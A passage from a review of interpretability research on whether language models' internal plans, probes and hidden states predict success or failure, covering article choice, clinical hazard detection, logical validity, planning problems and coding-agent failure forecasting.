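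These results do not show that planning lowers quality. The researchers selected only tasks that the Instruct model could solve, so its success rate could not differ between planning and improvisation. They never searched for plans in the 854 problems it did not solve. Those failures would be the most informative place to look, since plans might be just as common there as in the successes.

The labels also describe the Instruct model, not the base model that failed. The base model may have improvised on some of the 13 planning tasks, and Nainani and colleagues do not say how many of its six failures contained a plan.

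Task difficulty is probably the simplest explanation. Tasks that require a model to prepare for a later token may be harder than those it can solve one token at a time, and a weaker model will fail more often on harder tasks. Program length could add to the effect. If a plan anywhere in a program puts the task in the planning group, tasks with longer programs are more likely to be included, and longer programs also have more places for errors.

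A better test would sample many programs from one model for the same task, search each for plans, and compare the programs that pass with those that fail. The MBPP experiment used deterministic sampling, which yields one program per task, so it did not allow this comparison.

### Success without a plan, or after a change of plan

Both versions of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks, so the lack of a plan did not indicate failure there. The same model also succeeded without a detected plan when it ended its couplet about the carrot with "a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues inspected about 26,000 features behind the word "habit" and found two distinct groups. One responded to fragments of sound such as "et", and the other to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". They hypothesize that the two groups combined at the end of the line to produce "habit", which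 rhymes with "grab it" and means something a person feels compelled to do.

The tests look for specific words, so they could have missed a plan for the rhyme sound. It is safer to conclude only that Gemma-2-2B wrote a good line without choosing its exact last word in advance.

A plan may also change before it affects the output. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that this explains why early hidden states predict distant tokens poorly. A prompt written by a person differs from the text a model would write, so the model is at first uncertain how to continue and relies on general expectations. As it generates more of its own text, it becomes less uncertain and its plan shifts towards what the prompt asked for.

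Yan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to list 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. They used the models' hidden states to predict numbers further down the list. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variance for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan becoming more stable. However, the models always output their most probable token, which often produces repetitive lists, and repetition would make later numbers easier to predict even without a plan.

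In their other experiment, the models had to continue a list of 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so the true mean provided a standard of quality. When the true mean was 10, the first number from Llama-3.1-8B averaged −1.9 over 100 runs, and later numbers moved back towards it. When the researchers replaced the original samples with 64 numbers that the model had generated, its first number averaged 9.4. The experiment measured outputs, not plans, so it only suggests that a plan might start out wrong and then improve. If plans do improve this way, a detector that reads the plan at the first token will predict failures that never happen.

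### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen compare right and wrong outputs more cleanly, using much simpler tasks. They gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and checked whether the models continued with the right article. The expected noun needed "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105.

They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and was linked to the expected noun. It had to promote that noun or the start of it, or else the noun had to appear in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. All the models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time. The "an" examples separated them:

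| Qwen-3 model size | Choice of article when "an" was correct | Active planning features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always "a" | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes "an", more often in the larger model | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14 billion | "An" more than 80% of the time | Many when right, only slightly fewer when wrong |

In the two middle models, the number of planning features helps predict success. In the largest model, it hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and a detector that checked only whether a plan was present would nearly always predict success.

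Even the gap in the middle models may have a cause other than weak planning. A model could continue the sentence about financial records with "a bookkeeper", which has the right article for its noun. The researchers would still score the answer as wrong and find no features for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the models do not always plan for the intended word. Some descriptions may also be harder than others, so the gap is not evidence of within-task prediction either.

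Their interventions give firmer evidence that the features affect the model's output. In runs where the model had chosen correctly, they set the planning features to zero, which made "an" less likely. In failed runs, they multiplied the features by five, and performance on "an" improved greatly. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen features did not help.

Neither intervention had much effect on examples that needed "a", which is the more common article in English and the models' default. The researchers also estimated the share of total influence on the output that passed through the planning features. This share was higher in correct answers than in wrong ones for examples that needed "an", but slightly lower for those that needed "a", even though the two groups had similar numbers of planning features. A strong plan is therefore a sign of success only where the default would be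 wrong.

### The right number with the wrong verb

In a second task, Hanna and Ameisen asked the models to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1". All the models could produce "are". On the cases that needed "is", the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and models with 8 billion or more parameters got every case right.

The small models failed even though they could do the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number almost every time, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". A model could have calculated the number after the verb, so this does not prove that the number was already active before it. But the researchers did find planning features in models that performed poorly. When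 the answer was 1, less of the influence on the verb passed through those features in cases the models got wrong than in cases they got right.

The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models reacted differently to a wrong verb. Given "is" when several animals remained, they tended to write "1", which fit the grammar but was the wrong number. These models had no trouble with the sum either, so an early mistake in wording can spoil an answer that a model could otherwise get right.

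Maar and colleagues produced both kinds of error by steering Gemma-3-27B, which normally gets almost every such question right. When the answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number. On one question whose answer was 3, steering towards 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. The model never wrote "1" when the researchers only added "is" to the prompt, so the verb had not caused the wrong number. In this case steering had changed the target, and the model could state the wrong answer grammatically. The test covered only ten questions for each answer, and across the ten whose answer was 3, steering changed the number in just 9% of cases.

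Success at these tasks also depends on how researchers set them up. In another experiment, Maar and colleagues asked easy questions preceded by two sample answers, one with "a" and one with "an". Steering towards a different noun then shifted the choice of article in all 23 models, the smallest of which had 1 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen-3 models, which always wrote "a" in the other study, may have needed a clearer prompt as well as a stronger plan.

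### Strength and connections

Across these studies, having a plan predicts success only weakly, because many failed runs contain plans and some runs without plans produce good outputs. Whether the plan has the right target matters more, as the "max" example shows, and so do its strength and its connections to later computation.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes several ways a model can contain a sound mechanism and still fail. The mechanism may stay inactive, the model may apply it incorrectly, or competing mechanisms may override it. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models, the mechanism seems to stay inactive. Boosting their planning features repaired many "an" failures, so the connection from noun to article must already have existed, and the features were probably too weak to activate it. The base Gemma model's formula for tetrahedral numbers is a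 case of competition, since removing the minus sign was enough to correct it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the connections by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed. Boosting then had a much weaker effect and hurt as often as it helped. A feature for "accountant" evidently works mainly by activating intermediate features that promote "an". When they used the same noun features to steer ordinary stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. A strong representation of the noun is not enough to produce an article if the surrounding text does not also activate the mechanism for choosing one.

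The Spanish version of the task illustrates a missing plan more than a missing connection. The models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. They had few planning features, and those they had often responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Recall for "la" never exceeded 60%, and changing the features had little effect.

Studies using attribution graphs, which show how strongly each feature influences later features and the output, support the same conclusion, although they don't look specifically for plans. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examined questions that the model had to answer using supplied documents, comparing 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers in each dataset. In correct answers, evidence passed through more intermediate steps and was spread more evenly, while the graphs of incorrect answers were shallow and fragmented. *Verifying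 Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) found structural differences between correct and incorrect reasoning steps. In one arithmetic example, −(5 + (4 × 9)), amplifying a feature for multiplication corrected the model's error.

Amplifying a signal associated with success does not always help, however. In the study of code correctness that used sparse autoencoders, one direction detected incorrect programs with an F1 score of 0.821. Steering towards correct code was far less useful, with a correction rate of 4.04% and a corruption rate of 14.66%.

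The structure of a run also predicts its outcome only to a limited extent. *CodeCircuit* (2026) plotted the attribution graphs of correct and incorrect code and found that the correct ones often formed a dense cluster within the wider spread of incorrect ones. Many failures were near misses, with graphs much like those of valid code. One region contained only correct samples, so a graph there would be fairly strong evidence that the program was correct. Elsewhere, a well-connected graph could belong to a working program or a broken one.

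## Correct information inside, wrong answer outside

When the base Gemma model wrote a wrong formula for tetrahedral numbers, it also had features for the right one. Similar mismatches occur well beyond planning. A probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model's hidden states while the model outputs a wrong one. Researchers call this the knowledge-action gap, but the name overstates the evidence, because a probe shows only that the information can be decoded.

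Researchers measure the gap by comparing a probe's answers on new cases with the model's own answers. The size of the gap depends on how they score the probe and the model, and on what the probe learned from its training data.

### Missed hazards in clinical cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B flags hazards in 400 short patient cases. Physicians judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The model read each case and wrote advice, and a keyword search determined whether the advice flagged a hazard. By this count, the model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The paper reports the difference between these two percentages as a gap of 53 percentage points.

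The 53-point gap is the difference between the probe's AUROC of 98% and the model's sensitivity of 45%, which measure different things. Sensitivity is the share of hazards the model flagged, while AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, not on a threshold for flagging. A model that flagged every case would have a sensitivity of 100% and an AUROC of 50%. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly and the model 70% (281 of 400), a gap of 26 points.

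Even that figure is probably too high, because the keyword search missed some warnings. It looked for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the model often wrote about the patient in the third person. Sensitivity rose from 45% to 73% with a refined search.

The way the researchers assembled the cases may also have made the probe's task easier. A physician wrote 200 of them for the study, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, and 188 of those were benign. A classifier that called every physician-written case hazardous and every patient message benign would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe did better, so the source cannot fully explain its performance. But its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of the signal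 may come from the wording of the cases rather than from a clinical judgement.

### Four attempts to repair the answers

Basu and colleagues then tested methods for making the models use this information. They counted how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many correct detections it disrupted.

The first method used Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts. The researchers set the 20 concepts most associated with each hazard to chosen values. For the second method, they trained an auxiliary network to find sparse features in Qwen and raised the 20 most associated with hazards. The third and fourth methods are nearly identical forms of steering. Each adds the difference between the average hidden states for hazards Qwen caught and those it missed, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

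| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Sparse features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
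| Steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Random direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The concept method worked no better than changing random concepts. Nearly all of Steerling's concept activations were close to zero, so this layer probably contributes little to its answers. Raising sparse features had no effect, and raising random ones had none either. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. Their features may also have been poor, because they trained the auxiliary network on only these 400 cases.

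Strong steering did help. At strength 5, the layer-23 direction produced a net gain of 10 detections, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. The table also leaves out benign cases. A method that made the model flag everything would correct all 79 missed hazards and disrupt no correct detections, so we cannot tell from these counts alone whether a repair is worthwhile.

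### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success may reflect what it learned in training rather than what the model computed. The probe in the clinical study has one weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in a hidden state and was trained on 400 cases. With that many weights, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels on its training cases, including random ones. Testing the probe on new cases guards against memorisation, but not against shortcuts that also work on those cases.

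*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure this problem. A control task assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model was not trained on these labels, so a probe can predict them only by learning which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, if a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, the 97% would be weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

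Random labels do not reveal every shortcut, for instance when a probe has learned to tell physician-written cases from real messages. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) therefore compare probes with predictors that have no access to hidden states. In one test, Qwen3 models wrote conclusions to logical arguments, and a probe appeared to predict which conclusions were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818. The model's failures were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a reader could spot them from the text alone.

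### An answer lost to a biased threshold

Villuri and colleagues also give the most direct argument that the information isn't hidden. They showed Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, yes or no. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from its training data.

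This looks like a very large knowledge-action gap. But the answer depends on the difference between the scores that the model gives to two possible next tokens:

m = score(yes) − score(no)

The model answers yes whenever m is above zero. Villuri and colleagues found that m was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. But m averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero and was positive in all 1,200 cases, so the model answered yes every time. It had ranked the conclusions fairly well, but its threshold for saying yes was far too low.

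The researchers raised accuracy to 81% by changing only the threshold, from zero to about 2.9. They chose the threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mostly because the examples moved the average of m to zero.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of output scores | AUROC of probe | Accuracy with adjusted threshold |
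|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one for a more mundane reason: 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither "yes" nor "no".

On this account, all but a small part of the supposedly hidden knowledge is available to anyone who can see the output scores. The probe still beats the output scores in all three models, and it correctly judged 63% of the conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. But the probe also uses shortcuts. Its AUROC was still 0.817 on hidden states from a model given only the conclusion and not the premises, because some invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves.

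Basu and colleagues did not run this comparison. They could have asked Qwen for a yes or no on each clinical case and ranked the cases by m. If that ranking were nearly as good as the probe's, a better threshold might have corrected more errors than steering did.

A similar bias may explain some of the gaps that *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) reports between the accuracy of a probe and that of the model on the same questions. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was about 20 points more accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On most tests of factual knowledge, the difference was close to zero.

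For Llama, the largest gap was 29 points, on questions about age stereotypes. About half of the questions in this benchmark have "undetermined" as the right answer, but Llama chose it at most 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the probe. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning in training how often the answer is "undetermined", information that was not available to Llama.

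### A failed action that the output scores miss

A biased threshold cannot explain every case. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose an agent's next action from a fixed list. These models receive a record of the agent's past actions and an observation of its surroundings, which can conflict. In one example, according to the record, the agent has turned on a phone's Wi-Fi, but the screen shows that the Wi-Fi is off.

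The researchers created such conflicts in three settings: phone screens, a text-based household simulation called ALFWorld, and a simulated online shop called WebShop. When an action failed but the record described it as a success, the models still stopped, moved on or bought the item in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and setting.

They then tested whether hidden states distinguish real successes from failures when the record claims success in both. On phones, the output scores of the three open models had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, while probes reached 0.74 to 0.79. The probes scored 1.00 in the other two settings, but so did a classifier that read only the input text, because failures there leave obvious traces such as "Nothing happens." Phones are the more informative test because the text classifier scored only 0.59 across all phone cases, including those whose record made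 no claim, while the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80.

Adjusting the threshold on the output scores helped little, because the scores ranked successes and failures almost at random. On phones, the adjusted threshold gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on successes and failures) of 0.59 to 0.63, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the probe.

Activation patching suggests that this happens because the observation from the screen affects the decision first, and the false claim in the record then outweighs it in the last layers. In a 32-layer model, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues patched activations at the decision position between versions of the same phone case. At layer 24, this transferred 60% of the observation's effect on the decision but only 25% of the false claim's effect. By layer 30, the figure for the claim had risen to 62%.

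The researchers used the probe to veto decisions that depended on a failed action. They tested it on live agents and made 30% of actions fail silently. In WebShop, the veto raised task success from 8.5% to 13.5%, while random vetoes at a similar rate lowered it to 4.5%. In ALFWorld, the veto raised success from 42.5% to 61.2%, but random vetoes raised it to 58.2%, so most of the gain came from retrying. The researchers also had to train the probe on the agent's own runs. When they trained it on the constructed cases instead, success in WebShop fell to 2.5%.

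Further training can make a model's output reflect the information it holds internally. After the researchers fine-tuned one model on cases from the phone setting, it wrongly stopped after 47% of falsely reported successes, down from 91%. Its output scores had an AUROC of 0.84, higher than that of the probe on the original model. The improvement did not carry over to the other two settings.

### Planning problems where the knowledge seems absent

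In planning problems, a model may lack the answer altogether. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. Each problem has a starting state, a goal, and rules for when an action is possible and what it changes. The researchers fitted statistical models of ability to the results, and the one that best balanced fit and simplicity gives the probability of a correct answer as

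p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts a difference into a probability. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as working out which actions are possible now and what they would change. They interpret the second as working out what could ever happen, such as which facts can become true and which must become true on every route to the goal. The first ability improved strongly with model size, while the second barely changed.

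They then showed Qwen3.5 models proposed answers to these questions and asked whether each was valid. A probe was right 66% of the time on average, and the models 50%. The researchers sorted the cases into four types. They give the shares for two of them, and the other two follow from the averages:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | Successful: 34% | Externalization failure: 32% |
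| Probe wrong | Spurious: 16% | Latent absent: 18% |

An externalization failure is meant to be a case where the model has the answer but doesn't express it. But if the models had tossed a coin for every verdict, a probe with 66% accuracy would still be right and the model wrong in 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases. The 32% figure therefore does not show that the models had the answer in those cases and failed to express it.

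Differences between tasks are more informative. On questions about what an action would change, the probe was right 88% of the time, so the information was clearly present. On questions about which actions can ever become possible, or which facts must be true at some point in every plan, it was right only about 58% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models may largely lack the ability to work these out. A linear probe's low accuracy cannot establish that alone, since the information could be present in a form the probe cannot read.

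A second experiment supports their conclusion for one task, in which Qwen3.5-27B had to name a fact that could never become true. The model could use the information it needed but could not reliably generate it. It succeeded 57% of the time when it reasoned in writing, 70% when the researchers supplied a verified list of everything that could become true, and only 35% when it had to write a program to produce that list itself.

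The list helped about equally often in cases labelled "latent absent" (14.3%) and "externalization failure" (12.2%). Huang and colleagues had predicted that it would help more where the knowledge was absent. The labels are evidently of little use for determining what a model needs to answer a particular question.

### Legal moves and successful plans

A model can also have accurate information about each step and still fail to reach the goal. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to write complete plans in two simple environments. In Blocksworld, the model must stack blocks in a given order, moving one at a time. In Logistics, it must deliver packages by air.

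Probes identified the legal actions at a given step almost perfectly from the middle layers onwards. They were less consistent on facts about the state. In Blocksworld, a probe could detect whether the robot arm was empty but was poor at detecting which block was on top of which. In Logistics, a package's location was the hardest fact to decode. The model can therefore write good plans even though probes recover only part of the state. The probes' accuracy may vary partly because some facts are true much more rarely than others in their training data.

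Emami and colleagues also tested whether the model's output probabilities separated legal from illegal actions. They trained versions of the model on three kinds of plan: random walks, random walks that never return to an earlier state, and near-optimal plans from a conventional planning program. The Blocksworld results were:

| Training plans | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | All legal actions ranked above illegal ones | Goal reached, 6 blocks |
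|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeats | 99% | 36% | 53% |
| Near-optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 59% |

The model trained on near-optimal plans ranked legal actions above illegal ones in only 9% of tests, yet it solved every problem of the size it had trained on. The mismatch between its hidden states and output probabilities did not prevent this, because a planner needs only one good action at each step.

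The version with the best output ranking did worst on larger problems. With six blocks, 72% of its plans contained only legal moves, but none reached the goal. Probes for legal actions still worked well on these problems in all three versions, so their accuracy did not predict the failure. But the researchers analysed hidden states only from plans without illegal moves, so they could not test whether the probes do worse on plans with illegal moves.

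### When the parts do not add up

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a decodable error predicts a wrong final answer. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a mistake into an earlier step. Across five model variants, probes detected the mistake with AUROCs above 0.98. But the same probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the mistake would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53.

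When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the earlier step, the probes flagged a mistake much less often, but accuracy did not improve. In their standard mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without an inserted mistake, so many of their failures had other causes. The researchers trained these probes to detect mistakes, and a probe trained to predict outcomes might do better.

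In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) trained both kinds of probe on models that process images. The models saw up to eight cards, each describing an item's cost, weight, colour and compatibility with other items, and had to choose a set, usually of three items, that met every requirement. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but with eight cards it chose a valid set only 19.75% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the facts correctly for 362 of the 400 eight-card grids but chose a valid set for only 5.8% of those 362, so reading the cards together was not the main obstacle.

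Dai and colleagues probed the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it had written any of its answer. On problems with eight cards, probes for whether a given item belonged to the correct set had average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73, while probes for whether the model's answer would be valid reached only 0.52 to 0.61. Because all of these problems had eight cards, neither kind of probe could score higher by distinguishing small problems from large ones.

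Decoding individual parts of a solution is much easier than decoding the whole solution. If a probe classified each of eight items correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get the whole set right only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. The actual probes were far less accurate, so these results do not show that the models had found the correct set and then failed to report it.

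## Predicting success from hidden states

On the card problems that Dai and colleagues studied, probes predicted whether the whole answer was valid only slightly better than chance. In other work, probes have predicted success much more accurately, sometimes before the model has generated any tokens.

### Forecasts before the first token

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Di Cicco stored the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and recorded whether the model's first program passed its tests, which it did on 40% of tasks. A linear probe then predicted the outcome on unseen tasks with an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits.

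Long prompts often describe hard tasks, and prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state as a linear function of prompt length, subtracted the fitted value, and trained the probe on the remainder. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.842, so it uses much more than length. But length is a weak baseline. LiveCodeBench grades its tasks as easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well these grades, or the words of the prompt, predict success.

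In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to distinctive ones. On LiveCodeBench, probes for two small Qwen coding models scored 0.90 and 0.91, and the TF-IDF classifier came close, at about 0.85. The probes had a clearer advantage on maths, where the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.84 and the TF-IDF classifier 0.64.

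They also varied how long GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before answering. The probes had to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the most common of five answers would be correct:

| Reasoning setting | Accuracy on maths | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe gets worse as the model reasons more, while the nonlinear probe partly recovers. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still present at the high setting, but in a form that a linear probe cannot decode. These scores are noisy because they average three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems, and the model failed just two of those at the high setting.

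A larger test on nearly 3,000 school competition questions gives firmer evidence of the decline. The linear probe's estimates of how often GPT-OSS-20B would solve each question had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the real rates at the low setting and 0.40 at the high one. The nonlinear probe did not recover here, and its correlation fell to 0.11. Probes that predicted how hard students found the same questions had correlations of 0.83 or 0.84 at every setting. One likely reason for the decline is that when a model reasons for longer, more of the outcome depends on what happens after it reads the prompt. Its success rate also varies less between questions once it solves most of them, which leaves less to predict.

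Repeated attempts at the same prompt start from the same hidden state, so a probe on that state gives every attempt the same score. The probe can estimate how likely a model is to succeed at a task, but it can't predict which attempts will succeed. Lugoloobi and colleagues used such estimates to choose between models of different cost, and on one maths benchmark they matched the best model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

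### Forecasts during the reasoning

Once a model has begun to write, its attempts diverge, and a probe could in principle tell them apart. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's hidden states at the end of complete maths solutions. On 200 unseen problems, it separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. A probe on only the first reasoning step reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a TF-IDF classifier that used the text of that step. Yuan and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the model has information about its errors that does not appear in its text.

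That inference depends on how good the text classifier is. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) compares its probes with BERT, a pretrained language model, instead of with word counts, because if a strong text classifier succeeded, the results could be explained without internal states.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) illustrates how much predicting success depends on the method used. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic questions. A probe read the first 48 tokens of each answer, and Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for TF-IDF and 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens.

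The probe lost its advantage over text when Kirin compared it with a stronger text model. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin trained further on the same 48 tokens, reached 0.770. Its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, but on a second set of questions DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, also found that a hidden-state probe did slightly better than a text-based classifier. The probe scored 0.81 on hard maths problems for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The classifier, which used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77.

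*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports early forecasts of failure for agents, which act over many turns. After one round of the crafting game TextCraft, probes scored 0.86 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.81 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. On WebShop, the smaller model's probe score rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

### Separating tasks or separating attempts

All the AUROCs so far compare attempts at different tasks, so a probe could earn them by recognising which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, demonstrate this with two tasks from Django, a Python web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the attempts and scores every run by its task's success rate, 0.9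 or 0.1. There are ten successful and ten failed runs, which make 100 pairs:

| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

Ties count as half, so the overall AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, so despite its high overall score, the predictor cannot distinguish runs that will fail from runs of the same task that will succeed.

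The general relation is

A(overall) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(between),

where A is the AUROC over all pairs, over pairs from the same task, or over pairs from different tasks, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows. In the agent datasets for which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed it, w was below 0.002, so an overall AUROC depends almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks. (In datasets with several agents, they also hold the agent fixed.) With one attempt per task, as in Di Cicco's study, w is zero.

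Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts success. Bulut took about 192,000 maths solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by whether the model's other attempts at the same problem, usually only one, had succeeded. This score, which uses neither the hidden states nor the text, had an AUROC of 0.873, as high as those of many published probes.

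Bulut then rebuilt an earlier study's probe on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a public dataset with 256 solutions to each of 128 problems. The probe used the hidden states of the first four tokens and scored 0.849 overall, close to the 0.84 in the original study. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it scored 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). It did no better than chance at any of ten points up to the 512th token.

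The overall score also fell, to about 0.55 by the 32nd token. If the probe had been detecting how well the attempt was going, its score should have risen as the model wrote more. Bulut concludes that the probe was detecting information left over from the prompt.

### Repeated runs of coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the same comparison for agents. They analyzed the hidden states of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which attempted the same 500 software tasks ten times. Only tasks with both successes and failures can contribute to a within-task score, which left 174 tasks for Qwen and 142 for Laguna. The Laguna count excludes runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers dropped to limit memory use.

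They replayed the exact tokens of each run up to the end of turn 1, 3, 5 or 10 and trained linear probes at each of four layers on the hidden state of the last token the model had written. They kept all attempts at the same task together in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not memorise a test task's outcomes.

Testing at fixed turn numbers also matters. Some earlier studies stopped each run at a percentage of its final length, which nobody knows while the agent is still working. When the researchers rebuilt one published monitor, it scored 0.63 a quarter of the way through a run but 0.57 at a fixed turn that covered a similar amount of work.

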